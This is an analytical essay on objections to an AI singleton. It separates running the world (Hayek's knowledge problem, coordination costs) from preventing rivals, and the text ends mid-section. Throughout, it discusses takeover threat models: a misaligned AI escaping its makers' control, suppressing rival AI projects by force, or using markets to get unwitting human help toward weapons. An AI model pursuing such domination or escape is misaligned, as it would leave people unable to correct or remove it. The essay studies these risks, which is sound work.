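# Objections to AI Singletons: Running the World versus Preventing Rivals

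## What a singleton is and the two powers it needs

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applied it to the long-run future of humanity. A world government or a machine could be a singleton. The machine version has become one of the standard pictures of how artificial intelligence could go badly wrong, and critics have raised several objections to it. Some argue that the world is too complicated for any one agent to run. Others argue that no agent could gain, or keep, enough of a lead to suppress everyone else. These are separate claims, though they are easily confused.

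In rough outline, the scenario under attack begins when an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to do most of it itself. Progress then no longer depends on how fast human experts work, and the first project to reach this point pulls ahead, because a better AI does better research, which produces a better AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens next according to people who expect the leader to keep control of its AI. On this view, a small lead grows until nobody can close it, and the leader uses it to develop new weapons and defences, then stops all other AI programs by force or the threat of force. In the takeover version, the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. It escapes their control, and the AI itself becomes the party that prevails.

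A lead big enough for that last step is a decisive strategic advantage, which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. Whether a technology provides this advantage depends on the circumstances. One that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can ruin its enemies and still be unable to stop them from ruining it in return. To dominate, an agent might have to be safe from every existing form of attack and from those not yet invented.

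### Bostrom's two powers

In a November 1998 e-mail, Bostrom was still looking for a good definition of "singleton", but he was already sure that one could contain many independent minds. Later writers quote the definition in his short note *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005). It describes a single agency at the highest level with two powers. The agency could prevent "any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy", and it could exert "effective control over major features of its domain". Bostrom's examples of such features are taxation and the allocation of territory.

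The power to prevent threats is roughly domination, the ability to stop any other agent from threatening or displacing one's own supremacy, whatever else happens in the world. A rival is any agent, human or AI, that could come to pose such a threat. Bostrom's wording is slightly broader, because it also covers threats to an agent's existence that don't come from rivals. For example, a machine would be in trouble if its power stations failed for lack of spare parts. His wording also covers "internal" threats. Amadori and colleagues remark that a state that won an AI race might be unable to maintain stability at home, and this is as much a doubt about domination as a doubt about foreign armies would be.

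Control over major features of a domain, by contrast, is a limited form of administration, which means directing the detailed activity of an economy or society to produce wanted results. Bostrom's examples, taxation and drawing borders, are modest. A tax office has to know roughly what people earn, but it doesn't decide what bakeries make. Someone can draw a border while knowing little about what grows on either side of it. Governments do both every day within their own territory, with poor information. So a proof that no planner could run an economy in detail might be sound without refuting even this power, let alone domination.

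An old argument about the atom bomb shows how different the power to prevent rivals is from the power to run the world. In the comments under *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post by KatjaGrace (2014), one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had used its first few bombs on Soviet cities and built more before the Soviet Union recovered. Another doubted it, arguing that the Soviet Union had come back from losing a great deal of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, that it had a decent air force and air defences, and that it might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Both were arguing about military strength and endurance, and neither argument depended on whether Washington could have managed Soviet agriculture.

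Looser definitions blur the difference between running the world and preventing rivals. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that maps the possible courses of an AI takeoff, describes a singleton as one superintelligent agent that "controls everything". But its argument only requires an agent that can stop anyone else from rising. The reasoning is that an established singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress any similarly powerful agent, so singletons are stable, and therefore only the fastest route to one matters. The same reasoning works with the weaker definition. Pointing out that no agent could literally control everything may therefore seem to refute the argument, but it doesn't.

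### The singleton that nobody notices

A singleton need not be a central planner. In his note, Bostrom writes that a superintelligent machine might work in a way that left it "virtually undetectable" in the daily dealings of the people living under it. It might be no more than a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", guaranteeing security, say, or carrying out a few other minimal tasks of government. People under such a regime might trade, vote, sue one another and found companies much as they do now, but they could never build a second superintelligence, and they might put their repeated failures down to bad luck.

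Bostrom adds that a singleton need not have the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as micromanagement. It could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Such a singleton could leave prices, harvests and supply chains to the people who already deal with them, and benefit from the results without planning anything.

The passage distinguishes having a power from using it. To fit the definition, the hidden enforcer must be able to tax and to redraw borders, but it might never do either. A commenter in KatjaGrace's reading group made the same point in general terms, saying that a singleton is whatever has attained ultimate power and keeps it, however much of the world it then chooses to control.

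At the other extreme, LessWrong's *Singleton* notes that a singleton does not have to support a civilization and may obliterate it on coming to power. This destroyer has almost nothing in common with the quiet guardian, except that both keep rivals down and neither has to plan production. Once the destroyer has killed everyone, even controlling its domain is easy, because nobody is left to tax or to dispute the boundaries.

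Another member of the reading group proposed a singleton whose only power was to hold evolutionary selection pressures in check. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a singleton with so limited a capacity would not be very important, and that he was not even sure what it would mean. His reply seems fair for that singleton, but it doesn't apply as well to an agent that can stop every rival. Such an agent determines who holds power for as long as it lasts, and if its goals are bad, nobody can correct them.

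### What an objection can and cannot knock down

A singleton in Bostrom's full sense requires $D \wedge C$, where $D$ is domination and $C$ is effective control over major features of the domain. (His phrase "Among its powers would be" allows for further powers, but both of these are required.) An objection that establishes $\neg C$ therefore shows that there would be no singleton, but it leaves open whether $D$ holds. A dominant agent remains possible, so evidence that an AI would be bad at collecting taxes will do little to reassure someone who fears an AI that nobody can remove.

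To get from $\neg C$ to $\neg D$, the critic needs the linking premise that no agent can dominate the world unless it can also administer it ($D \rightarrow C$). This premise may be true, but it needs a separate argument, because showing that administration is hard does not establish it.

Losing either power is enough to rule out a singleton, but the consequences depend on which one is lost. If control fails, the agent may be unable to govern yet impossible to remove. If domination fails, the agent can at most handle much of the world's business while others keep the means to resist or replace it. That outcome could still be bad in many ways, but it is not the takeover scenario.

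So it matters which power an objection is about, and three questions are usually enough to tell. What does the objector say the agent can't do? Does the objection still hold if the agent doesn't care how well the economy and its people do? Does it still hold if the agent only needs to stop rivals?

Some objections to a singleton apply to running the world but not to preventing rivals. Suppose someone argues that no machine could rule eight billion people because none could work out what they all want for breakfast. This assumes that the machine has to know and serve people's wants. An agent that doesn't care whether anyone eats avoids the difficulty, and one that only needs to stop rivals can cut the power to a competing data centre without knowing what anyone wants. Friedrich Hayek's argument that useful economic knowledge is scattered among many people is a serious objection of a similar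 kind.

Another objection is that a second laboratory would finish an equally strong AI within a week, before the first could do anything about it. If so, the agent could not keep others from catching up. Making it indifferent to human welfare would not slow the second laboratory down, and telling it to concentrate on rivals would not help, because the objection is that it cannot stop them. This objection concerns domination, as does Robin Hanson's argument that no single project is likely to outgrow the rest of the world.

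Some objections would count against both powers. If any AI spread over thousands of data centres would inevitably split into conflicting copies, it could neither run an economy nor suppress its rivals. Other objections count against neither power, because they are not about what an AI would be unable to do. For example, even if a sufficiently intelligent AI would not want to rule, that wouldn't show that an AI that did want to rule would fail.

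*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system which optimizes alone in a world of other agents undermines its own results. In the usual mathematical model of a decision-maker, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $P$ is assumed to stay the same whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows. But people, firms and other AI systems observe the policy and adapt to it, so the agent ends up facing some $P_\pi \neq P$. In the paper's example, set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants while hundreds of people cannot get dinner. The paper argues that more capability may not help, because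 the harder an agent exploits a regularity, the more reason others have to adapt and the sooner the regularity disappears.

Here the agent cannot keep getting good results from a society that responds to it. But an agent that does not care whether anyone dines loses nothing when the tables are empty. It is harder to say whether the argument also applies to preventing rivals. Rivals adapt too, and the survivors of each method of suppression would learn something about how to evade the next. But the mechanism requires other agents who are still free to respond, and domination consists largely of taking that freedom away. The argument therefore applies mainly to running a society, though it is also a real warning about the period before an agent's dominance is complete. Trivedi and colleagues are not writing about takeover. They conclude that a superintelligence built this way would probably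 not cooperate, which is hardly a reason to worry less about one.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a purer case. It disputes the belief that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence will win a decisive strategic advantage. If AI capability is divided into numbered levels, advocates of racing seem to suppose that at some level $N$ an AI can overpower everyone still at level $N-1$. But progress may be smoother, with no single step decisive, and the leader would then need to be at level 30, for example, while its competitors were at 15. A lead that large is hard to gain if well-resourced competitors can steal the leader's model and are skilled enough to use and improve it. This objection concerns domination, because it doesn't depend on what the leader means to do with the economy. It makes a decisive lead less likely but doesn't rule one out, since the leader could still get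 fifteen levels ahead if its security held.

A single passage can also contain two types of objection. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) predicts that an advanced AI, once free of certain inherited biases, would probably conclude that it does better in a cooperative arrangement than as a singleton. This prediction is about motive, so it doesn't count against either power. A few lines earlier, the paper claims that rigid top-down control nearly always breeds pressure to challenge or redistribute it. If that held for a superintelligence as it has for human regimes, the pressure would be an internal threat in Bostrom's sense, and the claim would be an objection to domination. The paper supports the claim by noting that decentralized systems are common in nature and tend to be resilient. That is some evidence about which arrangements last when many organisms compete on roughly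 equal terms, but much weaker evidence about an agent that has already disarmed everyone else.

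## The objection that no one could know enough to run the world

The best-known argument that no single agent could run an economy began as an argument against socialism. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed that common ownership of land, factories and machines would abolish the markets that give these things prices, and that without prices nobody could rationally compare different ways of producing something. Two socialist economists, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. The board would lower the price of steel if it piled up unsold and raise the price if steel ran short. *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a post on the blog Streetwise Professor, traces their scheme to an imaginary auctioneer in Léon Walras's economic theory, who calls out prices and adjusts them until every market clears. Economists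 call this exchange the socialist calculation debate. Critics of AI takeover have borrowed Friedrich Hayek's contribution to it.

### Hayek's argument

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, first supposes, for the sake of argument, that a planner knows what everybody wants, how much they want it compared with other things, and what resources and techniques exist. Finding the best use of the resources would then be a problem of pure logic, which economists had already solved. Their solution requires the rate at which one good substitutes for another, at the margin, to be the same in every use. If a tonne of copper is worth two tonnes of zinc to one factory and three to another, a swap would leave both better off, so the plan can still be improved.

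Hayek then denies that any society faces this problem, because nobody has all the data. The facts exist only as incomplete and often contradictory bits of knowledge scattered among separate people.

Hayek thinks a planner could reasonably hope to collect scientific knowledge, since a body of well-chosen experts may have the best knowledge available. But much useful knowledge concerns what he calls the particular circumstances of time and place. One person knows that a machine is idle, and another knows that a warehouse holds enough surplus stock to cover an interruption in supply. A shipper makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Facts like these go out of date quickly, and almost everyone knows a few that nobody else does.

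Local facts matter because conditions keep changing. If a plan could stand for years, the planner could gather facts slowly. In practice, goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. In Hayek's view, statistics don't solve the problem either, because compiling them means lumping together items that differ in location and quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences.

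So the decision should rest with the "man on the spot". But that person knows little about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argues that prices make up for this. Suppose that a source of tin disappears, or that someone finds a profitable new use for it. Either way the price rises, and users of tin economize. Demand then rises for substitutes for tin, and later for substitutes for those substitutes. Hardly any of these people know, or need to know, what happened to the tin.

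Hayek objects that the information needed to run an economy never reaches a single mind, which is a more modest claim than many later versions of it. He concedes that it is "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the same result as the market. He adds that even this mind, running a small self-contained economy, would have to attach something like a price to each resource, because it could not rework the entire plan after every small change.

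### Too much data, or knowledge that cannot be sent

People have read this argument in two ways, and how much a very capable AI would change depends on the reading. On the computational reading, an economy produces too much data for any office to collect and process in time, so faster computers weaken the objection each year. Lange thought they would eliminate it. As Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* recounts, he came to describe the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and supposed that a computer could solve the equations in under half a second. In 1962 the Soviet scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network for planning, but the authorities balked at the price, which was more than a trillion dollars in today's money.

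On the epistemic reading, a bigger computer would not help, because the knowledge never reaches it in usable form. Some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi's standard example is riding a bicycle, which people do without being able to state the physics. Other knowledge does not exist until people trade. Cosmos Institute's example is the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. On this account, no survey could have found the demand, because people came to want the Walkman partly because it was on sale.

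The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) remarks that Hayek is famous for the computational critique, but that his essay is better understood as a general case for decentralization. The text supports this reading, since Hayek objects that statistics leave out information that no amount of processing can restore. But he writes much more there about scattered knowledge that already exists than about knowledge that competition creates, a theme he developed in later work.

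Researchers can test the computational reading much more easily than the epistemic one. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) simulates several planning arrangements and compares how well they allocate resources. It acknowledges that Hayek moved the question from solving a known optimization problem to discovering dispersed knowledge, and that its experiment does not yet give the competing institutions a common discovery problem. A central planner that does well in such a simulation has been given the data that Hayek said it could never have.

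### From planning boards to robots

On 11 July 2016, the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market organization, published *Fear Not Malevolent AI Robots*, which uses Hayek's argument against the idea of an AI takeover. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank with similar views, reposted the article. The article says the familiar story in which an AI builds smarter AIs until they enslave or exterminate humanity "ain't gonna happen" because of the distributed knowledge problem. It argues that no AI could know enough to control the world, because nobody can capture and assess all the information that arises from countless economic decisions by independent people.

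Another argument about ability draws on chaos theory. Tiny disturbances can make even simple physical systems unpredictable, and the article infers that an omniscient AI could not predict the weather two days ahead, let alone work out how to dominate an angry human race. The weather is a bad example, since ordinary forecasts are quite good at that range. *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, makes the argument more carefully and puts the limit for weather forecasts at about ten days. Uncertainty in a chaotic system grows exponentially, so beyond some point extra intelligence barely improves predictions. If parts of human behaviour are chaotic too, an AI would find it harder to gain precise, lasting control over a person.

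That would be a real obstacle to manipulation. But as one of their readers points out, people also find ways to cope with whatever weather comes, besides trying to predict it. Control often works the same way, as when a locked door keeps people out even though no one has predicted who will try to open it.

The argument from dispersed knowledge has a larger gap. The article shows, at most, that an AI could not plan production. It refers readers to Leonard Read's essay *I, Pencil*, an allegory about the millions of people whose unplanned cooperation goes into one pencil. It then concludes that an AI could not take over. This follows only if an agent must be able to administer the world in order to dominate it, a premise the article neither states nor defends.

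Near the end, the article turns from what an AI could do to what it would want. It predicts that a superintelligent AI would soon realize that humans make poor slaves and worse enemies, and would come to agree with Hayek that tyranny is not worthwhile. This prediction assumes that the AI would value the prosperity that free exchange brings and would still need human labour to get it. An AI with robots and no interest in human prosperity would have neither reason to hold back. The article's last line expresses pity for any AI that thinks otherwise, which concedes that an AI might try tyranny anyway.

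### Lee's two arguments

In November 2023 the journalist Timothy B. Lee published a more substantial version of this objection, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, in the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee distinguishes a weak thesis, that AI systems will eventually surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks, from a strong thesis, that a single system will master so many tasks so quickly that it can take over the world. He considers the weak thesis entirely possible but rejects the strong one. His essay makes two arguments about knowledge that are easy to confuse.

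One argument is an analogy with Hayek's case against socialist planning. Lee writes that the socialists pictured the economy as a chess board on which clever officials would move the pieces, and that people who fear a superintelligent takeover make a similar mistake by assuming that enough brainpower solves any problem. A lot of economically important knowledge is in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organizations, not in public data sets. Taken by itself, this is an argument about administration. On Hayek's account, the socialists' schemes failed because it was difficult to allocate resources well, and an AI that had the same difficulty would be a bad planner.

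The other argument is that knowledge of one field can't substitute for knowledge of another. Knowing a great deal about French literature doesn't help an AI design rockets. If intelligence depended mainly on computing power, the smartest AI could earn the largest profits, buy more chips and become smarter still, until it beat everyone at everything. If knowledge is the bottleneck, the best AI for rockets will probably come from companies that already know about rockets, and the best AI for chips from chip companies. The world's militaries and arms makers know how to manufacture weapons, and Lee thinks they are unlikely to share that knowledge with a rogue AI that wants a robot army. This argument is about domination, and it would hold just as well against an AI that didn't care about the economy, because it rests on potential rivals having knowledge that the AI needs and can't get.

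The argument proves less than it seems to, however. One system can know about both French literature and rockets, and digital knowledge is easy to copy. The rocket company's knowledge stays separate because the company guards it. So the argument depends on how well armies and arms makers keep secrets from a capable intruder. It also depends on whether they give AI systems access to those secrets for their own purposes, because an AI working inside a weapons programme would already have that access.

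Lee also stresses how much invention depends on trial and error. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light-bulb filament. An AI trying to build the microscopic weapons in Bostrom's scenarios would need years of experiments and a lot of human help, and Lee expects people to refuse unless they understand what they are helping with and why. When Lee raised the problem of trial and error in an interview, Bostrom answered that a smarter designer could choose structures that tolerate uncertainty, like Lego bricks that click into place without measurement. Nobody knows whether such designs exist. But Hayek's own example weakens Lee's claim that people would refuse to help without knowing why. Tens of thousands of people respond to a shortage of tin without knowing its cause, and suppliers fill orders every day without asking what the parts are for. An AI with money could use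 the market in the same way to get help from strangers who know nothing about its purpose.

The essay's most testable claim was Lee's suspicion that on many tasks AI would level off near human performance once it had absorbed what people know. Lee compared this to a physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after twenty textbooks and would not become superhuman by reading two hundred, because the rest contain little that is new to her. But AI did not level off in mathematics. By July 2026 frontier models were solving long-standing problems on their own, as the AI company Thinking Machines notes in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay otherwise sympathetic to Hayek. Textbooks don't contain the answers to open problems, so these models had passed the point where Lee expected progress to slow. They were also general-purpose systems from AI companies, whereas Lee had expected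 the best AI in each field to come from people who knew the field.

Thinking Machines offers an explanation that preserves part of Lee's case. In mathematics, the goal is fixed and easy to state, and all the relevant information is available to everyone. In fields where reasoning alone is enough, AI turned out not to be limited to what humans had already achieved. Success in mathematics doesn't show whether an AI can do without facts that other people keep private.

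### A model in which AI moves the decision to headquarters

A stronger reply to Hayek starts from the possibility that AI makes local knowledge transferable. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) explore this possibility with a small model of a business that has two local managers, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and a headquarters, $H$. The managers might run two cafés in a chain. Each café has physical assets, such as the shop and its ovens, which belong either to headquarters (centralization) or to its manager (decentralization).

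The parties first settle who owns what. Then each invests effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party what it adds when it joins the group, averaged over all possible orders of joining. Ownership determines what a party could earn if cooperation broke down, and so how much it gains by investing.

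Two numbers describe the technology. The coordination multiplier $\lambda \geq 1$ measures how much more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together. The autonomy parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how much of that effort's yield a manager could still obtain alone. Write $v$ for what extra effort adds when a manager works with headquarters and only one café's assets. Leaving out a term that is the same under both arrangements, a manager's incentive to invest is

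$$\tfrac{1}{6}\lambda v \ \text{ under centralization}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{6}v + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha v \ \text{ under decentralization}.$$

The first is larger when $\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the assets. So if the inequality holds, all three parties invest more under centralization, and the business produces more.

Suppose that $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. Then $\lambda$ exceeds the threshold of 1.6, so centralization is better. The manager's incentive is about $0.33v$ under headquarters' ownership and $0.27v$ under her own. If $\alpha$ rises to 0.5, so that she could do half as well alone, the threshold rises to 2.5 and the condition fails, because her incentive is now about $0.42v$ as an owner and still only $0.33v$ otherwise. Centralization might still be better, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Headquarters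 would still invest more if it owned everything, and its extra investment might outweigh what the managers hold back.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add another asset to the model, the manager's local knowledge, and present the result as a formal version of Hayek's argument. No one can use a café's equipment without this knowledge. If only the manager can hold it (if it is "inalienable"), owning the other café's ovens doesn't help headquarters in its dealings with one manager, because headquarters doesn't know how to use them. The multiplier $\lambda$ then drops out of the comparison. Headquarters invests the same amount whether or not it owns the equipment, and the managers invest more as owners, so decentralization is always better in this case.

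If AI can turn the knowledge into data or model weights, the knowledge becomes alienable, and headquarters can own it along with the ovens. The result then depends again on whether $\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$. They see AI doing this by digitizing records that were hard to search, extracting tacit skill from recordings of experts at work, and finding patterns that no person could have found. Their example is Walmart, whose headquarters can analyse detailed sales data from its shops and may now know more about surplus stock than a shopkeeper on the spot.

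The model treats processing power separately. With $N$ managers and a headquarters that can handle only $\bar{K}$ of their businesses at once, and with all managers alike, the sufficient condition becomes

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{\bar{K}}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

With ten cafés, $\alpha = 0.2$ and a headquarters that can handle five of them, the threshold is about 2.5. If headquarters can handle all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24. A coordination multiplier of 2 is therefore too low in the first case but high enough in the second, even though the cafés are the same. In this model, the computational reading of Hayek concerns $\bar{K}$, and the tacit-knowledge part of the epistemic reading concerns whether information is alienable, both of which AI could change.

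### What has happened so far, and what still favours the person on the spot

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralization mostly in American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples, and the manager carried out the plan. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its software generated each shop's restocking orders. The share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

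Nearly all of this happened before the AI systems that the model is about, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. In their one example of an AI running a business, Anthropic let a language model manage a small shop, which lost money after the model made some absurd decisions. Market concentration is also an imperfect measure of how centralized decisions are. Four giant retailers can each direct thousands of shops from a head office and still compete with one another, buy from independent suppliers and watch each other's prices.

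Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favour local decisions. Some knowledge may resist codification, including physical skill, the reading of faces and rare cases on which a system has little data. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for Earth, and a drone in combat may have milliseconds to respond. Machines, like people, cannot write contracts that foresee everything. Laws on competition, privacy and professional licensing can keep decisions dispersed, as can a preference for human judges and pilots. Local decisions may also do better in turbulent periods. They nonetheless expect the cases that favour local decisions to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

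The point about signal delay offers little reassurance to anyone worried about a singleton. Letting a rover steer itself decentralizes decisions without making the rover independent of whoever sent it. An AI could likewise let thousands of copies of itself make decisions on the spot without creating a rival, provided the copies kept the same goals.

### The defence of Hayek

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model concerns a firm, and an earlier paper makes the strongest objection to extending it to a whole economy. *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* (Davidson, 2024) argues that central planning inside an organization works only because markets outside it generate prices. Walmart's managers can decide what to stock because they can see what lorries, labour and rival products cost. A firm that absorbed the entire economy would no longer have these prices to guide it. If Davidson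 is right, evidence that firms can grow very large does not show that one of them could replace the market.

Davidson also distinguishes information, the stock of what people already know, from knowledge, which arises when people act in a particular setting and interpret what they find. AI is very good at collating information, so it might produce more planning but not better planning. Parts of the paper are dated, such as its classification of every existing AI system as narrow, but the argument about prices doesn't depend on them. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, similarly argues that abolishing the market also abolishes the entrepreneurs whose initiative drives it, and that no AI planner could recreate them.

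INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the newspaper's commentator Martin Sandbu argued that AI overturns the old assumptions of that debate and makes a socialist economy possible. Streetwise Professor responded with abuse and restated Hayek's argument that the information a planner needs is vast, local and often tacit.

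Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists with an interest in philosophy, responds directly to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. It imagines a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower's story but could not list the cues. A model trained on recordings of such meetings would receive only what somebody had chosen to record. The manager also shapes the conversation with her questions and will suffer if she judges badly. Cosmos Institute admits that Polanyi made a similar claim about driving and that self-driving cars now work well, but argues that driving is mostly perception and movement, while the bank manager interprets people.

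This plausibly describes the difference, but it gives little reason to think that the gap is permanent. An AI that held the meetings itself, asked its own questions and saw which loans failed would not be limited to somebody else's recordings. Cosmos Institute argues that even such a system could not notice when its categories had stopped fitting. That is a prediction about future machines, and the same sort of prediction proved wrong about driving. A reader of the essay suggests that AI could probably gather the local knowledge, but only at great expense, which seems a safer claim.

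Its argument about discovery is harder to answer. Nobody knew whether people would buy the Walkman until Sony sold it, and buyers' reactions changed what they and everyone else wanted next. More intelligence would not have revealed the result in advance. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model does not address this, because the local knowledge in it is something a manager already has and might hand over. But Sony's co-founder Akio Morita did not know the result either. He made a guess and tested it, and an AI could do the same. An AI in charge of production would therefore have to keep testing products on people who were free to refuse them, which would mean running something much like a market.

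Gregory Robson and Justin Tosi argue in *AI and Political Economy* that a planning AI would need even more knowledge, because it would have to track the relevant thoughts of everybody in the world economy in real time. Markets don't require this, since Hayek's users of tin manage without knowing anyone else's thoughts. Robson and Tosi add that the planner would have to model every other AI, including how those AIs model one another. This would be very hard in a world full of independent AIs, but a planner that had already disabled or absorbed the others would not have to do it.

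Thinking Machines restated Hayek's argument in July 2026. It argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is tacit, local, fleeting and private, and that a centralized AI would have the same trouble collecting it. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the alternative, AI models that customers can train on their own knowledge. But it also warns that a single place where a company decides an AI's values becomes "a locus of power to be captured", and that a power which needs nothing from people stops caring about them. Thinking Machines therefore still fears centralized AI, even though it accepts the argument that FEE took as proof that nobody need fear a machine ruler.

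### If the objection is wholly right

Suppose Hayek's defenders are right that AI will never capture tacit knowledge, that prices will remain indispensable, and that nobody can foresee what exchange will reveal. Then an agent that replaced the world's markets with a single plan would waste resources and serve people's wants worse than the markets had.

Hayek's argument doesn't show that no agent could rule. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes it as combining a diagnosis about knowledge with a claim about institutions, and both parts concern how an economy should make its decisions. A ruler can adopt Hayek's remedy as easily as a parliament can, by leaving markets alone, as Bostrom's hidden enforcer would.

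The conclusion also weakens if the agent has goals of its own. Hayek asks how to use resources well "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". An AI that serves only itself already knows its ends, but it would still lack knowledge of means. If it wanted tin, it would have to find out where the tin was, who could mine it and what to do when a shipment failed to arrive. If it had wrecked the market, it would learn this slowly and waste many resources along the way, which would leave it poorer than it could have been, possibly by a lot.

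The writer Luke Drago argues, more hopefully, that people throughout history have resisted planners' attempts to watch and catalogue them, helped by what the planners could not find out. Hayek's argument shows that a central authority would lack the knowledge to use resources well, but it does not establish Drago's claim, which is about domination. Whether the authority would also lack the knowledge to stop a rival depends on how much knowledge that requires.

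## The objection from the cost of coordination

Even an AI that had all the knowledge Hayek thought no planner could have would need many parts working at once, and those parts would have to avoid repeating or undoing one another's work. In human organizations, the work of coordination tends to grow faster than the organization. Economists speak of diseconomies of scale when each unit of output costs more as the producer gets bigger. An AI that ran the world would be the biggest organization ever, so its overhead ought to stop its growth long before it reached that size.

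### Why organizations stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why one big firm does not do all production. Using a market costs something, because people have to find out prices and negotiate contracts. A firm saves some of that cost by letting a manager give orders. But giving orders also costs something, so a firm grows only until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying on the open market or leaving the work to another firm. Coase expected the cost of organizing to rise as a firm's activities became more scattered and varied.

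Some of this cost comes from conflicting motives. Owners want profit, while a manager may want a bigger department, so the owners pay for audits and bonuses and still don't get quite what they want. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Some of the cost would remain even if everyone wanted the same thing, because messages take time to read and a plan can become too large for any one member to understand.

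The economist Oliver Williamson modelled the second kind of cost in 1967. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate the model and extend it. Let $a$ be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out, $s$ the number of subordinates per manager, and $N$ the number of workers at the bottom. Orders from the top pass through $\log_s N$ handovers, so the fraction that survives is

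$$A = a^{\log_s N}.$$

With 10,000 workers, ten subordinates per manager and $a = 0.9$, there are four handovers and about 66 per cent of the intentions survive. With 100 million workers there are eight handovers and 43 per cent survive. If $a$ rises to 0.99, the figures are 96 and 92 per cent. So the damage depends much more on how reliable each handover is than on how many workers there are.

Williamson's evidence for unreliable handovers came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people redraw a picture of an owl, each working from the previous person's copy. After eighteen redrawings, the picture was recognizably a cat. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and conjecture that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that its leaders know too little even to diagnose what is wrong. They support this with a simulation of how communication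 changes over time. The simulation makes the conjecture plausible for organizations that behave like it, but doesn't show how soon an AI would reach that point.

Canbäck (2004), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, used data from 784 large American manufacturers to test the four diseconomies on Williamson's later list: alienated employees, insulated senior managers, weak incentives and distorted communication. Canbäck found that these diseconomies hurt firms, and hurt growth more than profitability, though economies of scale and a structure of separate divisions offset much of the harm. All but distorted communication depend on human motives. Canbäck measured distorted communication by the number of layers in the hierarchy, and its estimated effect on growth was not statistically significant. This makes it harder to apply the objection to AI, because distorted communication is the diseconomy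 that an AI with no office politics would be most likely to share.

### Ten thousand agents and a hub

If each of $n$ agents contacts every other, there are $n(n-1)$ directed links. For 10,000 agents that makes 99,990,000, and doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the total. If each agent reports only to a central hub, there are 10,000 links, or 20,000 counting the hub's replies. A tree in which each manager has ten subordinates needs slightly more links than the hub but divides the reading among the managers.

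| Arrangement of 10,000 agents | Links | Senders that the busiest reader must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contacts everyone | 99,990,000 | 9,999 |
| Everyone reports to one hub | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tree with ten subordinates per manager | 11,110 | 10 |

The hub needs fewer links, but it has to do the coordinating itself. If each report ran to 500 words, the hub would have to read five million words in every round, notice which reports conflicted, decide what to do and answer everyone. If it stalled, the whole group would wait. The tree avoids this, but its top manager sees only summaries of summaries. This brings back the problem Williamson described with handovers, because even if digital messages arrive unchanged, a summary still leaves things out.

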